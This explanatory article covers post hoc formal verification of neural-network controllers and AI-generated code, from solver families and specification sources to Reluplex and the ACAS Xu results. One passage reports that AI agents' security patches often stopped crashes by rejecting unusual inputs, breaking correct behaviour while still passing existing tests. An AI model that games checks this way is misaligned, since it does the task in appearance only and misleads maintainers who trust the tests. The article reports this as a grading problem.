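# Formal verification of neural network controllers and AI-generated code after the fact

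## What formal verification proves, and what changes when it comes after the fact

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property on every input the proof covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. A year earlier, Turing had proposed "unorganized machines", a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The two lines of research had almost no contact until recently. Researchers are now combining them because neural networks have begun to steer physical systems and language models write code faster than people can review it.

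Trained networks and machine-written code are already finished when someone has to check them, and they often come with no precise account of what they should do. Post hoc verification means verifying an artifact that already exists, rather than building it together with its proof.

### Tests and proofs

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a toy function that is small enough to check by hand:

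$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1) + 3$$

Suppose $x$ can be any number from −1 to 1 and an engineer wants the output never to exceed 3.5. She tries −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and gets 3 every time, so all four tests pass. But every input above 0.75 breaks the limit. At $x = 0.9$, for example, the output is 3.8.

With the limit now set at 4, she cannot test every input in the interval, because there are infinitely many, but a short proof covers them all. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $2x - 1$ lies between −3 and 1. The larger of that number and 0 therefore lies between 0 and 1, and adding 3 gives an output between 3 and 4. The proof holds even for inputs that nobody will ever try, but it does not cover $x = 2$, which is outside the interval and gives an output of 6.

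*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes the same distinction between testing, which covers finitely many inputs, and proof, which covers all of them. It places runtime checks between the two because they examine every execution in production but detect an error only when it happens.

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do, in a form that a tool can check. For a network it usually has two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In the notation that Albarghouthi uses, which resembles the one Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969, the engineer's second claim reads

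$$\{-1 \le x \le 1\}\quad r \leftarrow f(x)\quad \{r \le 4\}$$

A counterexample is a specific input or run that violates the property, as 0.9 does for the limit of 3.5. Anybody can check one by running the system on it. The yearly competition for network verifiers uses this check when two tools disagree. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, and that running the actual network on its counterexample must confirm the violation.

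A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes these as the most important ways to classify verification methods from a safety point of view, and the competition's scoring also reflects both. A tool earns 10 points for correctly answering that a property holds or that it is violated, gets nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

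Many verifiers are sound but not complete because they use over-approximations, which are sets that contain every behaviour the system has and possibly some it does not have. Take $f(x) - 2x$ on the same interval. Its true values run from 2 to 5. A quick tool might use only the ranges of the two terms, 3 to 4 for $f(x)$ and −2 to 2 for $2x$, and conclude that the difference lies between 1 and 6. Every real output is in that range, but the value 6 is impossible because it would need $x = 1$ in one term and $x = -1$ in the other. If the upper limit to be proved is 7, the rough range is enough. If the limit is 5.5, the property is true but the tool has to return "unknown". Splitting the interval at 0.5 and checking each piece separately would prove it. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes the advantage of incomplete methods, which could already handle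 networks with several hundred thousand parameters and still gave a guarantee whenever they found a proof.

### The families of tool

A SAT solver decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. Albarghouthi gives an example with three clauses:

$$(p \lor q)\ \land\ \lnot p\ \land\ \lnot q$$

If $p$ means "pump A is running" and $q$ means "pump B is running", the first clause is a design rule that at least one pump runs, and the other two describe the situation an engineer fears, with both pumps stopped. The solver must set $p$ to false to satisfy the second clause and $q$ to false to satisfy the third, which makes the first clause false. Neither step left a choice, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which means no situation obeys the rule and has both pumps stopped. If the engineer deletes the third clause, she is asking whether pump A can be off, and the solver returns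 $p$ false and $q$ true as an example. On larger formulas, a solver also has to guess values, follow the consequences and back up when it meets a contradiction.

The example is trivial, but the same method applies generally. To prove a property, one describes a violation of it and uses a solver to search for one. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves the property because it means no violation exists. Ladner and colleagues describe the same method in the network competition, where each specification file defines what counts as a counterexample.

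An SMT solver extends this to statements about numbers and data. Instead of only true/false variables, its formulas can contain inequalities over real numbers, as well as arrays, strings and the fixed-width integers that computers use. Given the constraints $-1 \le x \le 1$, $y = f(x)$ and $y > 3.5$, it can return $x = 0.9$. If the last constraint is $y > 4$ instead, it reports that no solution exists. Albarghouthi prefers SMT solvers to rival optimisation tools largely because they can combine theories in one formula. Networks seldom run alone, and verifying the code that prepares text for a network, for example, requires reasoning about strings as well as arithmetic.

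Model checking exhaustively searches the possible states of a system for a violation of a property. The property can concern order in time, such as that every request eventually gets an answer, or that the doors never open while the train is moving. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, date the founding papers to 1981 and stress that a failed check returns an execution that exposes the source of the problem. The method needs a finite number of states, or a finite abstraction of an infinite system. The number of states grows quickly as variables are added, and thirty on/off variables already allow more than a billion combinations. Clarke, in a lecture also titled *Model Checking*, describes 27 years of work against this "state explosion". A common response is bounded model checking, which examines all runs up to a fixed length, usually by translating them into a SAT or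 SMT problem.

Abstract interpretation is the systematic form of the rough interval calculation above. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it for programs in the 1970s. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents each possible execution as a curve of the program's variables over time, and the program's meaning as the set of all such curves. No tool can compute that set exactly for every program, so an analyser computes a simpler region that encloses all the curves. If the region stays clear of the forbidden zone, which contains the error states, so does every execution. If it touches the zone, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. The method runs without human help and scales well. For example, the analyser Astrée has proved the absence of runtime errors in large aerospace control programs.

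In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, by contrast, a user can state almost any mathematical claim, including claims about infinitely many states, but somebody has to supply the proof. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks each step. Deductive verifiers for languages such as Dafny and SPARK fall between proof assistants and automatic solvers. The programmer annotates the code, typically with loop invariants (conditions that remain true on every pass through a loop), intermediate assertions, and measures that show a loop must end. An automatic solver then fills in the steps between the annotations. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies writing these annotations as the practical bottleneck, which is why many researchers now have language models write them.

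### Networks and controllers as functions

A feedforward neural network is a fixed formula with a large number of constants in it. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds one more constant, and usually applies the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole layer the calculation is

$$h_k = \max(0,\ W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

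where $h_0$ is the input, $W_k$ and $b_k$ hold the constants that training has set for layer $k$, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer usually leaves the maximum out. The toy function is a network of this kind with a single ReLU neuron.

Such a network is an unusually simple program. It has no loops, so a verifier needs no loop invariants. Verification is difficult because of the number of neurons that may be on or off. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly.

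A loop comes back when the network steers something. A controller is a function $\pi$ that takes the state of a physical system, such as position and speed, and returns an action. The action changes the state, the new state goes back into the controller, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues write this closed loop as

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\ \pi(x_t))$$

with $F$ (they use a small $f$) standing for the physics that carries one state to the next. The distinction matters for what a proof covers. Albarghouthi's example for a robot is that if there is an obstacle to its right, the network should not output "right". That property concerns one call of the network. Whether the robot ever hits a wall concerns the loop. Consider a cart that starts 10 metres from a wall, with a controller that provably never moves it more than 1 metre per step. The proof rules out a collision in the first nine steps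 and leaves the twentieth open. A proof about the loop also needs a description of the physics, and it holds only for systems that the description fits.

### What a finished artifact lacks

The older ideal in computer science was to avoid checking finished programs. Van Emden (2018), in *Correct by construction*, recalls Edsger Dijkstra's 1971 argument that proofs written as an afterthought bring severe trouble, while developing proof and program together takes less effort than programming alone. Correct-by-construction development follows that advice. As *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) describes it, the developer starts from a precondition and a postcondition and replaces abstract statements with concrete code one rule at a time, and the conditions attached to each rule guarantee that the program stays correct. The method is rigid because the developer may take only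 the steps that the rules allow. *P$^{3}$* (2026) applies the idea to machine-written code by having a language model settle a shared plan for program and proof before writing either, because a program written without regard to its proof may lack the structure that a clean argument needs. A trained network fits this scheme badly. Training adjusts its weights until it does well on examples, and no step refines a specification into code, although some researchers include a verifier in training so that the result is easier to prove safe. Ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer, in *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification*, call post hoc verification "notoriously difficult" and report a proposal to combine the two approaches, in which step-by-step construction supplies the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants for later verification without extra work.

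Without such a history, somebody has to find these things afterwards, and what is missing depends on the artifact.

Every weight in a neural network can be read, but the weights don't show what the network is supposed to do. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for writing the required properties in a file separate from the network. The network file holds the arithmetic. A person or another tool has to write the property file, which names the inputs and outputs and sets limits on them. For many networks, nobody could write a complete property file. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image, and that this is the reason for using a learned system in the first place. Verifiers therefore check narrower claims, for example that a slight change in brightness does not change the label. Methods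 from ordinary software are also hard to apply to networks. Ter Beek and colleagues note that deductive verification typically requires a detailed understanding of why a system works before anyone can state what to prove, and for a trained network that understanding rarely exists.

Generated code is often readable, but it may lack a record of the request behind it. Lahiri's example is the instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical language model writes code that keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once expected 1, 3, 4. A reader can see which of the two the code does, but not which one the user meant. A proof that the code keeps one copy of each number would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the code does what the user wanted. The same problem occurs in security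 software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, and the defects it lists include a transposed key derivation that had passed every proof obligation.

A binary, the executable file that a compiler produces, contains even less information. Its source may be lost or withheld, along with the comments, most names and the structure of the data. The remaining machine instructions each have an exact meaning, so a verifier with a formal model of the processor can analyze them. But it must first recover facts that the source would have provided, such as which bytes form an array and where one function ends.

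The term "black box", applied to all of these systems, covers two different conditions. An artifact is opaque if a person cannot read a meaning in it, and inaccessible if the person who wants to verify it cannot obtain the weights or the code. A network with published weights is opaque but accessible, while a company's well-commented source code is clear to its own staff but inaccessible to everyone else. Formal methods work surprisingly well on opaque networks, because a solver does arithmetic on the weights regardless of what any neuron represents, but they require access. Roy and colleagues keep the property outside the network file so that tools can verify the same file that runs in deployment.

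Outsiders who can only query a system can fall back on sampling. Ter Beek and colleagues describe statistical model checking, which runs simulations of a black-box system until there is enough statistical evidence for an estimate. For example, about 3,000 random runs without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, provided the system meets the same mix of inputs in use as it did in the trial.

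## Where the property comes from when nobody wrote a specification

When a finished controller or program has no written specification, the person verifying it can look for a property in the programming language, an older version, a test suite, records of past runs, the physics of the machine, or the documentation.

### Rules that apply to every program

Almost any program is wrong if it crashes, reads memory outside an array, or produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. If an array has $n$ entries and the code reads entry $i$, the condition is $0 \le i < n$. Overflow is harder to see. Suppose a search routine finds the midpoint of two positions by adding them and dividing by two. If it uses signed 32-bit integers, the sum must not exceed 2,147,483,647. Two positions of 1.5 billion each break this condition, and their sum typically comes out negative. A tool can generate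 both conditions from the code and the rules of the language, without knowing what the program is for.

It does need information about which inputs are possible. A tool that analyzes one function alone will report that $i$ could be −1, even if the rest of the program never passes −1 to that function. Somebody then has to add a precondition or accept the false alarm.

A more serious weakness is that a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. The security company Palo Alto Networks built a system, NOVA, that read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 8 per cent fell into the categories that crash-based testing handles well, such as memory errors. Many of the others were failures of access control, where software checks who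 a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they ask. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. The 8 per cent figure also depends on which kinds of vulnerability NOVA is good at finding.

A program can even satisfy "no crash" by doing less than it should. Researchers at Northwestern University had AI agents repair 112 real security bugs, then ran the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the genuine fixes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a patch in the style of the AI agents raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle, and the patch still passed PHP's existing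 tests.

### Older versions and existing tests

Where people already trust an older version or a slower program, the property can be agreement with it:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every permitted } x$$

Requiring the new version to match the old one suits changes that should preserve behaviour, such as translating a program into another language, and equivalence checkers can prove that the two match. For networks, exact equality is usually too strict. An engineer who shrinks a network to fit a small chip might instead require that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.01. Either way, the new version inherits the old one's errors. Agreement is also the wrong requirement for a bug fix, which has to change the result on some inputs and preserve it on the rest.

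An existing test suite contains small pieces of the missing specification. Anthropic gives the example of a test that a sorting function turns the list 2, 10, 5, 4 into 2, 4, 5, 10. One might generalise this to all lists by requiring that no element of the output is larger than the next and that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returns an empty list meets only the first and one that returns its input unchanged meets only the second.

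One test can fit many general rules. The example list has no repeated numbers, so a function that sorts and also removes duplicates would pass the test too. Whoever generalises the test has to guess which rule the original developer intended.

Anthropic also describes a property that needs no expected output. A program that saves data as JSON text should be able to read the text back and recover the original data. But a program can satisfy this property despite having two errors that cancel out. If it swaps day and month when writing and swaps them back when reading, it recovers the original data, but other programs misread the file.

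Fuzz tests, which feed a function many generated inputs and check for failures, are easier to generalise because they already accept arbitrary inputs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude turned existing tests into proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Invariants inferred from observed runs

In the late 1990s Michael Ernst and his colleagues built Daikon, a tool that infers a program's properties from its runs. It records the values of variables whenever the program enters or leaves a function. It starts with a long list of candidate rules, such as "$x$ is always 5", "$x$ is never greater than $y$" or "this array is in order", and deletes each one that a recorded run contradicts. It then reports the remaining rules that are unlikely to have held by chance. Ernst and his colleagues called these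 "likely invariants" because a later run could still break them.

A function is supposed to take a year and return the number of days in February, but the programmer forgot leap years, so it always returns 28. Somebody runs it on 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025, and a tool infers from those runs that the result is always 28. A verifier can correctly prove this for every year. But the property restates the bug, so if a programmer later corrects the function, the verifier will report the correction as a violation.

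If the function had been correct from the start, the same four runs would have produced the same inferred rule, but the verifier, which proved the rule for the faulty function, would have refuted it with 2024 as a counterexample. Trying to prove an inferred invariant can show whether it always holds or only happened to hold in the recorded runs. It can't show whether the invariant should hold, because all the evidence comes from the program's own behaviour.

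Inference works better when the bug is rare. If a function goes wrong on one input in a million, the recorded runs will probably show only correct behaviour, and a verifier may then find the input that violates the inferred property. An engineer can also infer invariants from a release that has worked for years and check whether the new release satisfies them.

Language models can draw on evidence that Daikon ignores, such as comments, function names and written requirements. Lahiri reports a study in which language models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions. The study used Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught only one bug in eight, but these included some that Daikon had missed, which shows that written descriptions can carry information about intent that program runs do not.

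### Relations between outputs

Sometimes nobody can say what the right output is, but everyone agrees on how two outputs should relate. Take a network that scores loan applications. If two applicants differ only in income, the one with the higher income should not get the lower score. This is monotonicity:

$$x \le y \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \le f(y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two incomes and everything else stays fixed. A verifier can check it by placing two copies of the network side by side and searching for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. Symmetry works similarly. If a car drifts one metre to the left of its lane, the steering correction should mirror the one for a drift of one metre to the right.

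Local robustness is the most common property of this kind for image classifiers. It requires that small changes to an input leave the label the same:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

The left side means that no single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The toy function $f(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1) + 3$ becomes a classifier if we label its output "high" when it exceeds 3.5 and "low" otherwise. The input 0.6 gives 3.2, so its label is "low". With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the largest nearby input is 0.7, which gives 3.4, so the property holds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the input 0.8 gives 3.6, so the label changes and the property fails.

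That second result may not be a fault. If "high" should begin at 0.75, the network's change of answer is correct and the property is too strict. Choosing $\varepsilon$ therefore involves a judgement about the task that does not appear in the formula.

Local robustness became a standard substitute for a specification because it needs only a set of example inputs and a perturbation size. Its guarantee covers only inputs close to those examples. Properties that relate a network's outputs to one another also don't establish that any output is correct. A network that gives every applicant the same score is monotone, and a controller that steers a car away from the centre of its lane can be perfectly symmetric. If a classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit, a robustness proof may show only that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered picture. Verifiers can rule this out by requiring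 the correct label instead of the network's own, but then somebody has to supply that label for each example.

### Limits from physics and from the domain

For a controller, the machine itself can supply the property. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2 / 2a$ to stop. If the gap to the obstacle ahead is $d$, the controller must keep

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

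A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs a gap of at least 25 metres. This rule has the advantage of not coming from the network, so bad training can't affect it, whereas a program's faults can affect the invariants inferred from it.

The rule is reliable only if its numbers are right, however. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a proof that assumed 8 m/s² doesn't cover that road. The rule also doesn't ensure that the controller does its job, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

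Software that doesn't control physical systems often has comparable rules. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes one for a blockchain, a shared ledger on which users pay a fee for each transaction. If the network accepts a transaction, the user must still be able to pay the fee when the network executes it later. The company proved in the proof assistant Rocq that a model of its design follows this rule, which took four person-weeks in July 2025. Like the braking rule, this one doesn't guarantee that the system is useful, because a ledger that rejected every transaction would satisfy it.

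### Documentation and prompts

A prompt, a comment or a manual page may contain the exact rule the verifier needs, but in ordinary language. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built Monty, a tool that uses a language model to translate such rules into checkable assertions. One of their examples is the rule that, if the position is valid, inserting an element into a Java list puts the new element at that position.

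The word "valid" is easy to mistranslate. A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2, but an element can also be inserted at position 3, the end. A formula that requires the position to be less than the length leaves this case out. To catch such errors, Monty has a model translate each formula back into English and compare it, clause by clause, with the original sentence. The formula with the wrong limit scored 0.525 out of 1, below the cut-off of 0.6, so Monty discarded it. Another candidate read well in English but failed when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "no object". When the remaining candidates differ in this way, Monty shows the user a concrete case on which they give different results.

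Liu and colleagues tried the method on 541 assertions for 22 Java classes. With a fairly small model, the share of returned translations that were correct rose from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. An automatic oracle that knew the right formula answered in place of real users, who will sometimes answer wrongly.

Several earlier tools chose between translations of the sentence by assuming that the code satisfies it. That can be reasonable for documenting mature software, but it defeats the purpose of checking AI-written code, because the faithful translation may be one that the code violates. Liu and colleagues therefore keep both the best translation that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates.

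Even a perfect translation into a formula doesn't correct or complete the original text. An out-of-date manual produces an out-of-date formula, and a case the prompt leaves open stays open. Automated tests of a specification can expose some gaps, but as Lahiri argues, only the user can finally settle whether it is correct.

### How much a missing rule costs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how useful the missing property would be. The paper defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause a crash, so a tool needs the rule to detect the violation. The researchers tested whether a language model could infer the rule.

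Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment on 21 known bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the repair. In the blind trials it had to infer the violated invariant, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 submitted inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input made the old and repaired versions behave differently, so the repaired program served as the reference.

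Two of the four methods relied mainly on the model's reading and reasoning. Agentic code review found 11 bugs in the blind trial and 20 in the informed trial. Informal correctness proofs, which are arguments about the code that no proof assistant checks, found 8 in the blind trial and all 21 in the informed trial. The other two methods combined the model with conventional tools and did much worse. LLM-assisted fuzzing found no bugs in the blind trial and one in the informed trial. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once and uses a solver to find which inputs reach a given point. This method also found no bugs in the blind trial. In the informed trial, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

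Using informal proofs, the model missed 13 of the 21 bugs when it lacked the rule and none when it had it, so it could evidently reason well enough about the code in all 21 cases. In code review, it found nine more bugs with the rule than without it. These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary specification would help, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, and the model would first have to find the one that the code broke.

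These bugs might also have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Memory could raise the blind scores by supplying a rule the model had not inferred, and the true gap would then be wider.

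Newer models inferred more. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised in the memory test, they found zero, one and five respectively, so the improvement does not come from memory alone. Help Net Security reports that the researchers still consider "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" a challenge.

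Outside the benchmark, informal proofs did well on software whose central rule is common knowledge. They found more than 100 bugs in the Linux component that checks whether small programs, called eBPF programs, are safe to run inside the kernel. They also showed that the compiler for the language Rust could accept code that uses freed memory, even though the code used only the part of the language meant to prevent this.

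| Source of the property | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generic safety conditions | No crash, out-of-bounds access or overflow | Wrong results and missing permission checks |
| Reference program or older version | The new version behaves like the old one | Errors that both versions share |
| Generalised tests | A tested behaviour holds for all inputs | Cases where the generalisation guessed wrongly |
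| Inferred invariants | The program always does what it did in the recorded runs | Bugs that were already part of its normal behaviour |
| Relations between outputs | Monotonicity, symmetry or local robustness | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Physical and domain limits | The system stays within stated limits | Wrong physical assumptions and failure to do the job |
| Documentation and prompts | The code obeys the translated text | Mistranslations and anything the text leaves out |

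## Turning a neural network into constraints that a solver can decide

A solver can check whether a network violates a property once the input region, the network and the bad output are written as constraints on a shared set of variables. The property holds if no values satisfy all the constraints.

Most of these constraints are linear. A region such as $-1 \le x \le 1$ is a pair of inequalities, and each layer's multiplications and additions are equations. The ReLU function makes the problem difficult because it follows one linear rule for negative inputs and another for positive ones.

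### One example in full

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

$$N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

We want to prove that $N(x) \le 1$ on the whole interval. This holds at a few trial points, where $N(-1) = 0$, $N(0) = 1$ and $N(0.5) = 0.5$. To prove it in general, we negate the property and look for an $x$ in the interval with $N(x) > 1$.

The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ receives a number between 0 and 2. Since this is never negative, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and we can write $x + 1$ in its place. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is unstable, which means that its input can be positive or negative within the region. If $h$ stands for its output, then $N(x) = x + 1 - 2h$, and a violation requires

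$$x + 1 - 2h > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad x > 2h$$

We still have to state that $h = \max(0, x)$. We can do this with a binary variable $d$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le x + 1 - d, \qquad h \le d$$

If $d = 1$, the third constraint becomes $h \le x$. Together with $h \ge x$ this gives $h = x$, and because $h \ge 0$, $x$ cannot be negative. But a violation requires $x > 2x$, which is true only for negative $x$.

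If $d = 0$, the constraints $h \ge 0$ and $h \le 0$ give $h = 0$, so $h \ge x$ implies $x \le 0$. A violation requires $x > 0$, which is again a contradiction. There are no other cases, so the property holds on the whole interval.

With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, a violation requires only $x > 2h - 0.5$. The case $d = 0$ then has solutions, such as $x = -0.25$, which gives $N(x) = 0.75$.

### Two ways to write a ReLU

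For an SMT solver, a ReLU is an if-then-else expression: if $x \ge 0$ then $h = x$, otherwise $h = 0$. The constraints with $d$ belong to mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the general form for a neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$:

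$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - l(1-d), \qquad h \le u\,d$$

The example has $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. Only unstable neurons need a variable $d$, so the verifier first computes $l$ and $u$ for every neuron to find the unstable ones.

Accurate limits also make the problem easier to solve. A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting $d$ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. It fixes $d$ at 0 or 1 only if that problem has a solution. In the example it never has to, because $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge x$ already contradict $x > 2h$. Networks with many unstable neurons are rarely so easy, and loose limits make them harder. If we replace the limits −1 and 1 with −1,000 and 1,000, then $d = 0.5$ allows $h$ to be as large as 500 at $x = 0$, compared with 0.5 under the correct limits.

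Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the limits for all possible images, rather than only for the slightly changed images under study, the average rose to 58 seconds and the solver had to examine about 650 subproblems per image instead of two.

### How Reluplex postpones the case splits

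A network with 300 unstable neurons has $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver that considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when other steps fail.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for deciding whether linear equations and inequalities have a common solution. Simplex gives the variables trial values that together satisfy the equations, though some may lie outside their variables' limits. It then picks a variable that is outside its limits and changes another variable to bring it back within them. Sometimes it first has to rearrange an equation so that a different variable stands alone on the left, a step called a pivot. If no other variable has room to change in a way that would bring the first one back, the constraints have no solution.

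Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. Suppose we want to know whether the output $y$ of $N$ can be 0.4 or less, where $y = x + 1 - 2h$.

1. The search starts at $x = 0$ and $h = 0$, so $y = 1$, which is too large.
2. A pivot and an update raise $h$ to 0.3, which brings $y$ down to 0.4. The linear constraints now hold, but the ReLU constraint fails, because an input of 0 should not give an output of 0.3.
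3. Reluplex repairs the neuron by setting $x$ to 0.3. With $y$ still at 0.4, the equation pushes $h$ up to 0.45, so the two values disagree again.
4. The next repair sets $x$ to 0.45, and $h$ moves to 0.525. Both values approach 0.6 but never reach it.
5. After five repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex splits. In the "on" case $h = x$, so the equation gives $x = 0.6$ at once.

The answer is yes, since $N(0.6) = 0.4$. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment. In the small example in their paper, a few repairs lead to a solution without any split.

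Splitting also narrows the limits on other variables, which can fix more neurons. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons fixed all the others. When a case ends in a contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once. The researchers proved the method sound and complete, but their program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle lead to a wrong answer.

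### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

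Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

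| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If a much slower intruder is far away, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
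| 4. The same if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. If it is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
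| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. A nearby intruder leads to "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. A distant intruder leads to "clear of conflict" (a different network from property 6) | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network's output on that input differed from the table it was meant to replace, a discrepancy that simulations had already pointed to. The developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so it was the property that needed correction.

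All ten properties concern a single call of a network, so they don't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision.

### What replaced Reluplex

In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with several other solvers on eight simple problems about two of the aircraft networks, allowing four hours for each problem. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Every problem had a satisfying example, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find examples, not how well they prove that none exists.

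The mixed-integer encoding in that comparison used one very large constant instead of separate limits for each neuron, which probably slowed Gurobi. With tight limits, Tjeng and colleagues' method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label. They also verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons.

The direct successor to Reluplex is Marabou, which began as a new implementation of the same procedure. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), Marabou's default procedure now adds up how far each ReLU constraint is from holding and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing one neuron at a time. In the example with $y \le 0.4$, this could mean minimising the gap $h - x$ subject to the linear constraints, which gives a solution such as $x = h = 0.6$ without the endless series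 of repairs. The new version was at least ten times faster than an early version of Marabou on 263 of 745 test problems.

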